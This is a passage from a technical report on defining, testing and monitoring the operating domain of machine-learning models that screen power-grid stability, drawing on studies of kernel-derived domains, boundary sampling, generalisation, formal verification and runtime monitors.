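The same group divides the data a component may receive into six categories, each defined relative to one domain. Nominal data is correct and lies in the interior of the domain, such as a weekday with a load of 11 gigawatts, a wind and solar share of 30 percent and all lines in service. An edge case has exactly one parameter at its limit, such as a load of 14 gigawatts on an otherwise ordinary day. A corner case has several parameters at their limits at once, such as a load of 14 gigawatts, a wind and solar share of 60 percent and two lines out of service.

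Some corners of the box fall outside the domain. In the aviation example, one such corner is at zero speed and 15,000 feet, because no airport has a runway that high. The example model's domain excludes the corner at 8 gigawatts and 60 percent because it violates the relation between load and share.

Outliers are points outside the domain, such as the one produced by the storm that takes out five lines. An outlier can also show that the domain is too narrow. In the take-off example, heavy cargo aircraft often exceed the speed limit, so the designers either meant to exclude them or missed a requirement. If electric heating pushes the example grid to 14.3 gigawatts every January, the company must likewise ask whether it meant to exclude that level or missed a requirement. Outliers should therefore be reviewed regularly as well as rejected.

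An inlier is a wrong value that looks plausible. In Kaakai and colleagues' example, a scaling error turns an altitude of 20,000 feet into 2,000. On a grid, a load of 15.2 gigawatts might be outside the domain, but if a data link fails and the software counts the missing substations as zero, the load could appear to be 13.2 gigawatts and pass the check. Kaakai and colleagues suggest comparing independent inputs to catch such errors. This works well on a grid because generation has to equal load plus losses and net exports, so a load reading that is 2 gigawatts too low should stand out against separately metered generation.

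The last category, novelty, is the most troublesome. A novel point meets every written condition but should be outside the domain, and would be if the engineers had listed one more parameter. In the take-off example, the missing parameter is air temperature. On a grid, it could be how large consumers behave during faults. Some large sites, such as data centres, may disconnect themselves when a fault makes the voltage dip. EirGrid's *MPID345 FRT Update & Alternative Solutions Assessment Information Paper* examines whether extra inertia and other grid equipment could deal with this problem. A total load of 11 gigawatts is within the example model's range, but if a tenth of it would disconnect during a fault, the grid may respond in a way that none of the training simulations covered.

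A check of the written domain cannot detect novelty, since it covers only the listed parameters. Monitoring the output can help when a novel input produces an impossible value, but not with the example model, which can only output "stable" or "unstable". The main defence is to search hard for missing parameters during development. The Irish operators already quantify the parameter missing from the example, with a 900-megawatt limit on the total demand and exports that a single fault could disconnect. A model's developers could add the same quantity to their domain, and the troublesome operating points would then be ordinary outliers.

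### Domains from experts and domains from data

Engineers have traditionally written domains from their own knowledge, early in development. This lets them give physical reasons, exclude dangerous conditions that nobody has ever recorded, and include conditions before they occur. According to EirGrid and SONI's *Operational Policy Roadmap 2025 2035*, the Irish operators permanently lowered the minimum number of large conventional units from eight to seven in 2024. Records from under the old rule would contain little or no normal operation with seven units, so a domain drawn from them would exclude what is now routine, whereas an engineer could have added it on the day of the change.

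The interviews by Heyn and colleagues show where the expert method fails. Interviewees had no accepted way of telling whether a domain was complete. They often made assumptions about operating conditions without recording them as such, so colleagues could not distinguish them from facts. Function developers often had little part in defining the conditions. Because nobody was sure of the right conditions, teams started with a domain that was too strict and widened it in small steps, which took time and could leave the system overcautious. Most interviewees worked for car makers or their suppliers, but grid companies that buy models from vendors will probably recognise the problem of undocumented assumptions.

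The alternative is to derive the domain from recorded data. The simplest way is to take the smallest and largest recorded value of each parameter, which again gives a box. A somewhat better method is to use the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the samples. In two dimensions, it is the shape enclosed by a rubber band stretched around them.

A convex hull can enclose conditions that nobody has tested. Many hydroelectric turbines vibrate badly in a middle range of output, so operators run them below or above it. The records contain plenty of samples at low and high output but hardly any in between. A convex hull around these samples includes the whole middle range, so the model would pass a validity check based on the hull there.

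### Deriving a domain with kernels

Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, propose a method that follows the samples more closely. It has the following steps.

First, engineers sort the recorded samples into those inside the domain and those known to lie outside it, and set some of the inside samples aside for later. The software then merges samples that differ by less than the resolution of the instruments. Merging matters for a grid because a quiet night can produce a hundred nearly identical records. In one test with artificial data, duplicates distorted the resulting region considerably, and merging them corrected most of the distortion.

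Next, the software places a kernel around each remaining inside sample. A kernel is a smooth bump that equals 1 at the sample and falls towards 0 with distance. For sample *i*, its value at an operating condition *x* is

αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ Σₖ (xₖ − xᵢₖ)² / wᵢₖ²)

where *k* runs over the parameters and wᵢₖ is the width of the kernel in parameter *k*. The software takes the widths from the data. With 1,000 samples, a sample that has close neighbours gets a width of up to about 2.6 times the typical gap between neighbours. An isolated sample gets a much narrower kernel, so one odd record cannot bring a large area into the domain.

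The software then combines the kernels into a single affinity:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

The affinity lies between 0 and 1, and it is high if *x* is very close to one sample or fairly close to several. For example, if the kernels are 0.5 gigawatts wide in load and 5 percentage points wide in wind and solar share, *x* might have a load of 11.5 gigawatts and a share of 35 percent. A sample at 11 gigawatts and 30 percent is one width away in both parameters, so its kernel value is exp(−1), or 0.37. A sample at 12 gigawatts and 35 percent is one width away in load only, so its kernel value is exp(−½), or 0.61. Together they give an affinity of 1 − (1 − 0.37) × (1 − 0.61), or about 0.75. A third sample at 11.5 gigawatts and 40 percent, also with a kernel value of 0.61, raises the affinity to 0.90.

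An operating condition is inside the domain if its affinity reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the point in the example is outside the domain if two samples are nearby and just inside if there are three. The developers set the threshold last, using the samples they set aside.

Before that, the software makes sure that the known outside points stay outside. A kernel never falls quite to zero, so a point that engineers have ruled out may still have a high affinity because inside samples surround it. The method therefore sets a ceiling, lower than the threshold, on the affinity of these points. The software finds the outside point with the highest affinity. If that affinity exceeds the ceiling, the software shrinks the kernel that contributes most to it by a fixed factor, then checks again. Christensen and colleagues prove that this procedure always ends, with every known outside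 point below the ceiling, but the guarantee doesn't cover dangerous conditions that are missing from the list.

### How well the kernel method worked

The validation on a real application uses aviation data, which describes encounters between aircraft as seen by a collision avoidance system with a vertical and a horizontal part. One test ruled out encounters in which two aircraft are within 300 feet of each other vertically and at most 8 seconds from their closest approach, then measured what share of the points from this forbidden region each method wrongly accepted. The convex hull accepted 54.7 percent. The kernel method accepted 4.2 percent when it used only samples from inside the domain, and 0.55 percent when it also used samples from the forbidden region.

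The main test used 622,110 recorded states for the vertical part and 385,925 for the horizontal part, and compared the results with domains known from earlier research. Over 99 percent of the points that the method accepted were truly inside those domains. But at the threshold set from held-out samples, it accepted only 59 percent of the test points inside the vertical domain and 46 percent of those inside the horizontal one, mainly because the recorded flights had never visited large parts of either. A grid company should similarly expect a domain that contains few conditions that don't belong there but leaves out many rare, valid ones.

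The method is not clearly more accurate than older statistical techniques, several of which were slightly better at separating inside from outside points on artificial two-dimensional problems. Its main advantages for a safety case are that the same data gives the same region regardless of sample order, and that an auditor can recalculate any result from the formula. The method is weaker when there are many parameters. In an artificial problem with five parameters and 1,000 samples, a fixed threshold of 0.5 wrongly accepted 86 percent of the points outside the domain, so developers can't simply choose a round number as the threshold.

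Christensen and colleagues caution that their method finds where data is dense, which is not necessarily where operation is safe. A dangerous condition that occurs in the records stays inside the domain unless somebody marks it. They have not tested what happens when engineers mislabel samples, or when conditions in operation differ from those during development. They want the method to support domains written by experts, not replace them.

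The method is also meant for parameters that vary continuously, but a grid line is either in service or out. A company could derive a separate region for each of the 821 topologies, but it will have hardly any records for most pairs of outages.

Its kernels also treat parameters as independent near each sample, but load, wind and flows on a grid often move together, so the method needs more samples for such data. In a test on a narrow diagonal band with only 100 samples, the kernels reproduced the band poorly, and kernels that followed the diagonal did somewhat better.

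The last problem is the choice of data. Nearly all recorded operating points are secure, while a screening model's domain must also include insecure ones. The developers could instead use the simulated training points, which include insecure conditions. But if they generated those points by sampling throughout the written ranges, the kernels will mostly reproduce those ranges.

A sensible approach is for engineers to name the parameters, list the topologies and write down the exclusions they can justify, then run the kernel method on the records as a check. Gaps in the records inside the written domain show where the company may lack evidence. Dense groups of records outside it show that the domain excludes ordinary operation. In either case, an engineer can review the finding and then add a relation or ask for more training data.

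The energy sector has some experience with domains derived from data, though mostly for smaller systems. In *Identifying the validity domain of machine learning models in building energy systems*, Rätz and colleagues (2023) compared 15 algorithms that detect unfamiliar data and evaluated five of them on building energy systems. They calibrated the algorithms to the particular machine-learning model, which is sensible because two models trained on the same data can fail on different inputs. Their work supports the general approach but doesn't show that it scales to a transmission grid, which has far more possible configurations than a building.

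### When the conditions resist specification

Dario and colleagues point out that engineers often use learned models where they cannot write a full specification, so one could object that a written domain gives false confidence.

Much of this objection does not apply to grids, because checking the operating conditions is easier than performing the task. It is hard to predict the outcome of 500 contingencies, but easy to check whether the load is below 14 gigawatts and which lines are out.

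The objection still partly holds, because the example domain describes the grid with a few summary figures, while the model may take in thousands of voltages and flows. A total load of 11 gigawatts can be spread over the substations in many ways, some of which put far more power on the long import lines than others. Engineers can add regional loads or the flows on those lines as parameters, but each addition requires more data, and the kernel method already worked poorly with five. Some unfamiliar inputs will therefore meet every written condition, and only a separate monitor that examines the model's full input could detect them.

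The objection is stronger for models that work on images or free text. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) accepts this difficulty but concludes that the conditions of use must be defined, because general-purpose models have so many possible applications that evaluating their risk is otherwise intractable. On this view, a company that cannot describe those conditions has a reason not to use the model for that purpose, or to narrow the purpose until it can. For example, engineers can enumerate and check the outputs of a language model that may only select one study from a fixed list.

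A written domain also has to describe only the conditions for which the company has evidence, and anything else is outside by default. The engineers who wrote the topology row did not need to foresee the split busbar, because it is not one of the 821 arrangements they permitted. This default protects the company only for listed parameters. If nobody had thought to ask how the load behaves when the voltage dips, it would not have excluded data centres that disconnect during a fault.

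## Testing the model across the whole domain

A company that writes down a domain claims that the model works everywhere inside it. For the example model, the claim covers all 821 topologies and almost every permitted combination of load, wind and solar output. The company needs evidence from all these conditions, and most of it has to come from unstable cases, because the dangerous error is labelling an unstable contingency "stable".

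### Finding enough unstable cases

The company's own archive contains little evidence of where the grid stops being stable. It gains about 105,000 five-minute records a year, but nearly all of them show a secure grid. Giraud, Charles and colleagues (2025) conclude in *A Dataset Generation Toolbox for Dynamic Security Assessment* that such data is biased and lacks the rare, critical operating points a classifier most needs.

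Engineers can instead invent operating points and simulate them. If they choose generator outputs and loads at random, they tend to get the opposite imbalance, because most random combinations break some limit. Few points from either source lie close to the boundary between secure and insecure operation, where classification is hardest. Only 110 of 4,000 random points fell in a narrow band around the boundary on a test grid with 39 buses (the nodes of a grid model), and 138 did on a grid with 162 buses.

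Giraud and colleagues search for the boundary deliberately. They measure stability by the damping ratio, which describes how quickly an oscillation dies away after a small disturbance:

ζ = −σ / √(σ² + ω²)

Here σ is the rate at which the oscillation grows and ω is its frequency. A negative ζ means the oscillation grows until the grid becomes unstable. In the study, an operating point counts as secure if it is within the operating limits and its least damped oscillation has a ζ of at least 3 percent.

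The search begins by discarding impossible conditions. For a random point that breaks the limits, the software finds the nearest point that satisfies a simplified version of them. Everything beyond a plane through that nearest point must also break the limits, so the software discards the whole region. After up to 100 of these cuts on the smaller grid and 400 on the larger, it draws 4,000 starting points from what remains. It then takes a "directed walk" from each feasible starting point, changing the generator outputs in whichever direction moves ζ towards 3 percent fastest and taking smaller steps as it gets closer. Once ζ is between 2.75 and 3.25 percent, the software saves the point and looks for others around it. In the finished datasets, 85 percent of the points for the smaller grid and 79 percent for the larger lay in this band.

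The researchers then trained simple decision trees on 10,000 points from each of three sampling methods. The table gives F1 scores for the 162-bus grid. F1 combines the share of "secure" labels that are correct with the share of secure points the tree finds, and a perfect score is 1.

| How the training points were chosen | F1 on points spread over the whole range | F1 on points close to the boundary |
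|---|---|---|
| Spread over the whole range | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| Random, but concentrated around known boundary points | 0.97 | 0.48 |
| Directed walks | 0.99 | 0.72 |

The first tree would score very well on random test points, but it is close to useless at the boundary. A test set therefore needs boundary cases as much as a training set does. The comparison somewhat favours the third tree, because directed walks also produced the boundary test points. On another dataset for the same grid, balancing secure and insecure points raised the boundary score from 0.59 to 0.85.

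This study covers only small disturbances on an intact grid. To cover contingencies, the developers of the example model would need another measure of distance from instability, such as the largest angle difference between any two generators after a fault. They would also have to repeat the search for each topology, since the walks change generator outputs but never switch a line.

### How many cases are enough

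If the model misses a share *p* of unstable cases, the chance that it misses none of *n* independent unstable cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A company that sees no misses in *n* such cases can say, with 95 percent confidence, that the miss rate is below 3/n.

Based on the earlier risk estimate, the model must have a miss rate of 0.1 percent if the company does not count on the protection behind it. Showing this takes about 3,000 unstable cases without a miss, which is fewer than four per topology if they are spread evenly over 821 topologies.

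Four cases give very little evidence about one topology. The 3/n rule is too rough for such small numbers, and the exact calculation gives an upper bound of 53 percent on the miss rate. A model that missed a tenth of the unstable cases in some topology would still get all four right about two times in three. The 3,000 cases support a claim about the model's average performance over the domain, but the grid is in one topology at a time, and it may stay there for weeks while a crew repairs a line.

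The model also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. With a true miss rate of 0.05 percent, half the permitted rate, it gets through 3,000 cases without a miss only 22 percent of the time. At 0.01 percent, it passes 74 percent of the time. A single miss raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the company would need about 4,700 cases. It should fix the number of cases and the permitted number of misses before the test starts, because a team that keeps drawing new sets of 3,000 will eventually get one with no misses by luck.

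The cases must also be independent. Twenty unstable contingencies at one operating point share the same load, wind and topology, so a model that gets one right will probably get most of the others right. Points one megawatt apart on a directed walk are practically the same case. If the testers draw cases mostly from the boundary, they measure the miss rate on hard cases. To estimate the rate in operation, they have to weight the results by how often each condition occurs.

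All this is a strong argument for a narrow domain. The table shows the total if the company wants 3,000 clean cases for each topology separately:

| Permitted outages | Topologies | Unstable cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| At most one line | 41 | 123,000 |
| At most two lines | 821 | about 2.5 million |
| At most three lines | 10,701 | about 32 million |

The company can also choose an intermediate domain. Suppose its maintenance planners expect to use only 60 of the 780 pairs of outages next year. A domain with the intact grid, the 40 single outages and those 60 pairs has 101 topologies and needs about 300,000 cases. An unplanned second outage would then usually put the model outside its domain, which is inconvenient, but the domain would include only topologies on which the model had been tested.

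The remaining way to save effort is to assume that a good result in one topology carries over to similar ones. Several recent experiments provide evidence about this assumption.

### Conditions the model has never seen

*Exploring extrapolation of machine learning models for power system time domain simulation* (Arowolo, Stiasny and Cremer, 2025) tests a neural network on two kinds of unfamiliar condition in a nine-bus grid. The network predicts how generator angles, voltages and other quantities develop over two seconds after a disturbance. In one experiment, the training data contained changes in generator output of up to 50 percent either way, and the test data contained reductions of 50 to 70 percent. The worst error in any quantity rose from 0.03 to 0.15. In the other, the training data contained outages of four lines, and the test data contained outages of two others. The worst error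 rose from 0.01 to 4.22.

Adding 100 simulations of the new outages to the training data cut the error by about two orders of magnitude. But an operator can do this only for outages it knows to simulate, and it could have included those from the start. Losing one line changes a nine-bus grid far more than a national one, so the factor probably doesn't carry over. The simulations also included only cases that stayed stable. Still, the result suggests that the company can be somewhat relaxed about a load slightly above the tested range, but not about an untested topology.

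A newer approach needs much less data for each contingency. In *Revisiting data-driven dynamic security assessment with a tabular foundation model*, Arowolo, Yang and Cremer (2026) used TabPFN, a model that its developers trained once on 100 million artificial tables. TabPFN takes labelled examples as part of its input and labels new rows without retraining. The test grid had 68 buses and 22 contingencies, each a short circuit that ends when a line trips. A case counted as unstable if the angle between any two generators reached 360 degrees within ten seconds.

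The researchers withheld one contingency at a time, then gave the model ten labelled examples of it. They also withheld all contingencies at one location and again supplied ten examples. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of stable and unstable cases that the model labels correctly, on which random guessing would score 50 percent. The model scored 87 percent for a new contingency and 80 percent for a new location.

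For a control room, the share of missed unstable cases matters more:

| Test | Labelled examples | Unstable cases missed |
|---|---|---|
| Known contingency, tested separately | 12,000 | 3.6 percent |
| All 22 known contingencies in one model | 1,200 per contingency | 9.9 percent |
| New contingency | 10 of the new contingency | 16.4 percent |
| New fault location | 10 of the new contingency | 21.8 percent |

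Even in the best row, the miss rate is 36 times the example model's target. Developers could reduce the misses by making the model label doubtful cases "unstable". In the example, the only downside would be extra computing time. The model also performs worse on some contingencies than the averages suggest. For one contingency, only 1 percent of the cases were unstable, and the combined model missed about 41 percent of those unstable cases.

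The experiment applied every fault to the same intact network, though each fault left a different line out. Arowolo and colleagues describe poor generalisation to changed topologies as a key obstacle to practical use, and their results don't remove it. So the 80 percent doesn't predict performance on a grid with an unfamiliar pair of lines out, which could be better or worse.

In *Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power Flow*, Sanghi, Bhagavathula and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of neural network to calculate load flows on grids of 30, 57 and 118 buses. They then tested the networks on a 500-bus grid that was not in the training data, and measured how far the predicted flows violated the balance of power at each bus.

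Penalising power imbalances during training, instead of deviations from a solver's answers, improved two of the three networks. Randomly varying the electrical properties of the lines during training reduced the third network's average imbalance by up to 54.6 percent. Training on all three small grids together was no better than training on the best one alone, and worse than training on the 500-bus grid. Removing extra lines and generators at random gave inconsistent results, possibly because some of the altered grids could not exist.

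The imbalance at the worst bus was again much higher than the average, by up to 45 times, and in one case it reached 775 where the mean was 17. An average over 500 buses can look tolerable even when the flows around one substation are badly wrong. A utility should therefore be cautious about a vendor's test results from another company's grid. They may show that the method is sound, but they are weak evidence that the model works on the utility's own network.

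### Which protection tasks carry over

*EvEMTBench* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2026) is a public benchmark for machine learning in protection, the relays and related devices that detect faults and disconnect equipment. It contains simulated voltage and current waveforms from four grids between 20 and 345 kilovolts. The benchmark fixes the tasks, the measurements a model may use, and the split between training and test data. All the waveform sections from one simulated event stay on the same side of the split, so a model is never tested on an event it was partly trained on. A grid company should likewise keep all snapshots from the same afternoon on one side of the split.

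Fault detection transferred to new grids much better than fault location. When a model had measurements from both ends of the line, its balanced accuracy in detecting faults on an unfamiliar grid was mostly between 0.87 and 0.98. With measurements from only one end, it fell to about 0.50 for some combinations of grids. Models that located faults from one end were wrong by 27 to 34 percent of the line's length. Always guessing the average position gives an error of about 30 percent, so these models had learned almost nothing that transferred to new grids.

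The most worrying result came from changed conditions on a familiar grid. For each task, the researchers followed the usual procedure of picking the model that did best on validation data resembling the training data. In 8 of 12 fault-detection tests, this was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. In several of these tests, its balanced accuracy fell to about 0.50 under the changed conditions because it reported a fault nearly all the time. On one grid it scored 0.499, while a simple current threshold scored 0.916. No test on familiar data would have revealed this failure.

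New test conditions can also be too easy. On the same grid, the error in locating faults fell from 16.1 to 5.2 percent of line length under the new conditions. But those conditions had a single operating point and only five possible fault positions, so the lower error is not evidence of robustness. Judging a claim that a model "generalises" requires knowing what the testers changed and whether the change made the task harder.

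### Scores that hide missed faults

Even under familiar conditions, the choice of score can hide a large difference between models. In *Protection-Oriented Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Fault Detection in Power Systems*, Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues (2026) tested three learned detectors on 9,022 simulated faults on a 90-kilovolt double line. All three scored above 0.999 on the area under the ROC curve, a common measure of how well a detector separates two classes across all thresholds, where 1 is perfect.

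The researchers then set each detector's threshold to raise a false trip signal in at most about 0.1 percent of the short time windows without a fault. At that setting, the best detector missed 0.007 percent of the windows with a developed fault and the worst missed 1.99 percent, about 280 times as many. In the first window after a fault began, the three missed 2.1, 10.8 and 29.3 percent. Their headline scores were too similar to show a buyer these differences.

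False trips were also more common per event than per window. After a fault had cleared, the learned detectors gave a false signal in 0.12 to 0.16 percent of windows, but because each event contains hundreds of overlapping windows, 11 to 17 percent of events had at least one. A relay that trips on a single signal would trip falsely far too often, although requiring several signals in a row might help.

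The overlap also matters for the 3/n rule. Each detector made 10.4 million predictions, but Oelhaf and colleagues don't treat neighbouring windows as independent, and there were only 9,022 faults. Two detectors always gave a trip signal within 40 milliseconds. If the 9,022 faults were independent, this would support an upper bound of about 0.03 percent on the chance of failing to do so. Using the number of predictions as n would make the bound appear to be less than one in a million.

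### Corrupted inputs

A test also has to cover inliers, the wrong but plausible readings that meet every condition of the written domain.

Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, propose measures for agents that recommend how to relieve overloaded lines. Their tests change the data that the agent receives while leaving the simulated grid untouched. They define robustness as how well the agent keeps working under these changes, and measure it by:

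- the performance it loses, using the reward score from its training
- how often its recommendation changes, and how different the new one is
- how long the grid survives before it fails
- the reward it earns per action, since needless switching costs money
- which inputs most easily change its recommendation

Resilience means recovery, so its measures include how far performance drops, how long the decline lasts and how long the agent takes to recover.

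They tried these measures on an existing agent on a 14-bus grid and averaged the results across 35 simulated runs. One source of corruption imitated ordinary faults by setting a random reading to zero or multiplying it by a random factor, for half an hour on average. When it introduced a new error in 20 percent of the time steps, the grid survived about 95 percent as long as without errors. Another altered the readings by up to 10 percent in directions calculated to make the agent's preferred action look worse, and the agent also coped with these changes.

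The last source was a learning system trained to find the most damaging moment and type of corruption. Under its attacks, total reward, survival time and reward per action all fell below 30 percent of their normal values. It changed the agent's recommendation 53 times per 1,000 steps, compared with 6 for random errors at the 20 percent setting and fewer than 2 for the calculated alterations. A company that tested only random faults would have concluded that this agent was robust. The test shows how badly the agent can perform under attack, but whether it needs to withstand a deliberate attacker depends on how well the company protects its data links.

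Tjhay and colleagues leave it to future work with the people responsible for operations to decide what values should count as a pass. For the example model, the overall target for misses is a natural threshold. The developers can corrupt readings by amounts that the state estimator would let through, count how many unstable contingencies change to "stable", and add these to the misses counted under that target.

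### Guarantees over a whole region

No matter how many points testers sample, the model's label could still change between two of them. An article in IEEE Power & Energy Magazine (2022) raises this objection and describes an alternative, formal verification, which proves how a neural network behaves at every point of a continuous region.

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, introduced the method to power systems. Their network computes two scores for an operating point, y₁ for "safe" and y₂ for "unsafe", and the higher score determines the label. Take an operating point x₀ that the network labels "safe", and a box around it in which each input may change by at most ε. The computer then solves

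minimise y₁ − y₂ over all x with |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every input *i*

If the minimum is positive, the network labels every point in the box "safe". If it is not, the solver returns a point where the label changes, and engineers can simulate that point. If the simulation shows that the grid does become insecure there, the network is right. Otherwise, they have found an error and can add the point to the training data.

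An exact solution is possible because these networks consist of simple parts. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs to get a number *a*, then outputs *z* = max(a, 0). If the engineers know that *a* must lie between a lower bound L (below zero) and an upper bound U (above zero), they can describe the neuron with a variable *r* that is either 0 or 1:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ a, z ≤ U × r, z ≤ a − L × (1 − r)

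These conditions force *z* to be 0 when r = 0 and to equal *a* when r = 1. Everything else in the network is linear, so the whole problem becomes a mixed-integer linear program, for which good solvers exist.

Each neuron that could be on or off within the box doubles the number of combinations, so 50 such neurons give about 10¹⁵. Solvers can rule out most combinations without trying them, and tighter bounds L and U fix many neurons as on or off in advance, but the computing time can still grow very quickly. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis demonstrated the method on grids of 9, 14 and 162 buses.

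The guarantee covers only the network's labels, not the grid's actual stability. If the true stability boundary runs through the box, a proof that the network labels every point "safe" shows that some of the labels are wrong. To use the result, the company needs other evidence that the grid is stable throughout the box. For the example model, that evidence comes from simulations at individual points, so verification cannot replace sampling, but it can show that the labels don't change erratically between the samples.

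The guarantee is stronger when a formula defines the right answer. For example, if a neural network proposes generator settings, engineers can calculate the resulting line currents and voltages, which have known limits. A verifier can then find the largest violation of any limit over all permitted loads. A test set can miss this worst case because it includes only some of those loads.

*GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (2023) describes how to rewrite grid problems, including the grid's physical equations, in the format that modern verification programs accept. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) then verified all the operating limits for neural networks that choose generator settings on grids of 57 to 793 buses, which they report as a first for large systems.

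They did this partly by not computing exact answers during training. Their software passes bounds through the network layer by layer, which is fast but can overstate the worst case. Suppose two neurons always output the same number, between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but a method that tracks only each neuron's range gives anything from −1 to 1. The software uses linear bounds, which track how each neuron depends on the inputs and so avoid some of this error. An overstated bound is still safe, because the true violation cannot exceed it. The training penalises large bounds, so the network learns to have a small worst case as well as a small average error.

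"Verified" here means that the researchers have proven a limit on the largest violation, and that limit need not be zero. How easily a neural network can be verified depends partly on what it outputs. If it outputs generator settings and leaves a conventional solver to calculate the voltages elsewhere, the bounds cannot be carried through that solver, because it works by repeated correction. A network that outputs every voltage directly is easier to check, but it has many more outputs and its predictions may not balance supply and demand exactly.

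A utility can't yet formally verify the example model across its whole domain. A national transmission model can have several thousand buses. The networks that Giraud and colleagues verified take only the loads as input, so each proof covers one topology, and the utility would need 821 proofs. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) presents a stability method meant to work on many grids. The method uses formal verification for small systems, but searches for counterexamples by sampling in medium-sized ones, where a proof would take too much computation. The paper calls validity on the medium-sized systems "almost assured" because the same networks and rules apply to both. This argument is reasonable, but a safety case should not present it as a proof.

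### Narrow the domain or gather more evidence

The company should divide the domain into parts where the model may perform differently, starting with one part per topology, and calculate the upper bound on the miss rate in each. A part stays in the domain if its bound is below the target. If the bound is too high because there are few test cases, such as four cases without a miss, more testing may bring it down. If it is too high because the model performs badly, as with 30 misses in 3,000 cases, more testing will only confirm the problem, and the developers have to retrain the model or exclude that part.

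Where evidence is merely missing, the choice depends largely on processor time. In the example, about 2 of the 500 contingencies are unstable at a typical moment, so finding 3,000 unstable cases at random takes about 750,000 simulations, or 6,250 processor-hours. If the developers can sample near the boundary so that half the cases are unstable, they need only 6,000 simulations, or 50 processor-hours plus the time for the search. Running the full simulation in place of the model in the control room occupies 50 processors, or 50 processor-hours for every hour the grid spends in that topology.

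Testing a topology is therefore worthwhile if the grid will spend more than a few hours in it, or more than about five days if the developers can only sample at random. Leaving rarer topologies out of the domain and simulating them when they occur takes less computing, but the 50 processors must be available at short notice. A company without those processors still has no evidence that the model works in the untested topologies, even if it is tempted to keep them in the domain for lack of an alternative.

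Narrowing the domain to exclude known errors can make a model look more reliable than it is. Suppose a test produces five misses, all in the same three topologies, and the developers remove those three and report that the model made no errors in the rest of the domain. This is true, but they drew the new boundary around the errors they happened to find, and different cases might have exposed errors elsewhere. The 3/n rule applies to the narrower domain only after a test on new cases.

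## Detecting inputs outside the domain

Test results apply only while the grid is inside the domain, so the control room needs software that detects when the grid leaves it. The software can't rely on counting the model's mistakes. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 papers, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) point out that the correct answers are often unavailable while a system is running, so engineers watch for changes in its inputs and outputs instead. The example model's "stable" labels are an extreme case of missing correct answers.

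### Three kinds of monitor

Dario and colleagues sort monitors by the problem each one should catch:

- A domain monitor compares the operating conditions with the written domain. It should reject a load of 15 gigawatts.
- An out-of-distribution monitor looks for inputs unlike the training data, including those that meet every written condition. It should react if a permitted load of 11 gigawatts is spread over the substations in a way the training data never contained.
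- A model-scope monitor looks for inputs on which this particular model is likely to be wrong, however familiar they are. It should catch the ordinary afternoon that the model mislabels anyway.

They also limit out-of-distribution monitors to the input data. They classify any monitor that uses the model's internal values or output as a model-scope monitor, because an unusual internal value could come from an unusual input or from the model processing a normal input incorrectly.

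This departs from common usage, since most published "out-of-distribution" methods read internal values. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), another aviation paper, differs from both. It puts out-of-distribution detection on the output side and reserves "out-of-model-scope" for inputs that fail to activate the internal features the model relies on. A buyer should therefore ask which signals a monitor reads and which errors its developers tested it on.

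### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues tried one monitor of each kind on a network that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. They trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways. The domain monitor checks the aircraft's position and attitude against six permitted ranges. The out-of-distribution monitor measures four properties of the image (brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges) and rejects the image if any is extreme compared with the training images. The model-scope monitor compares the network's internal values with those from its correct detections.

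The test used 2,212 images of 79 other runways. The first three columns give percentages of all images, and the last column can be calculated from them.

| Monitor | Wrong results rejected | Wrong results accepted | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2 percent |
| Domain | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6 percent |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9 percent |
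| Model-scope | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1 percent |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7 percent |

Together the monitors caught nearly half of the errors, and the errors they caught overlapped only partly, which supports using more than one kind of monitor. But the last column shows that the domain and out-of-distribution monitors hardly improved on the 20.2 percent error rate that rejecting images at random would leave. They removed errors mainly because they rejected many images. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors which reject so many correct results are not yet good enough for safety-critical systems.

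A second test used images damaged with blur, fog, noise or extra brightness. The domain monitor could not detect the damage because the aircraft's position data stayed the same. Under the strongest noise, the network failed on 81.6 percent of images. The out-of-distribution monitor rejected all of those failures, while the model-scope monitor caught about one in 17. Under a medium "frosted" blur, the network failed on 38.6 percent of images, and the out-of-distribution monitor caught fewer than a sixth of the failures, presumably because this blur barely changes the four properties that monitor measures.

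The division and the order of the checks also apply to grids, although the percentages do not. The domain and out-of-distribution monitors can run before the model, and the domain monitor should run first because its rules are the simplest to verify. A grid company has an advantage over the runway team because its monitor can compare the model's inputs directly with the training data.

A grid's domain monitor also has a disadvantage, because it usually reads the same state estimator as the model, whereas the aircraft's position comes from different instruments than the picture.

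When the researchers ran their domain check on the 12,212 training images supplied with the dataset, only 64 percent were inside the domain, and they removed the rest. A grid company should run its own domain check on the training data before it relies on the check or the data.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) explains why unfamiliarity is a rough proxy for model error. It defines a model's scope as the set of inputs that the model answers correctly. Two models trained on the same data can therefore have different scopes, but the same inputs would be unfamiliar to both, because unfamiliarity depends only on the training data.

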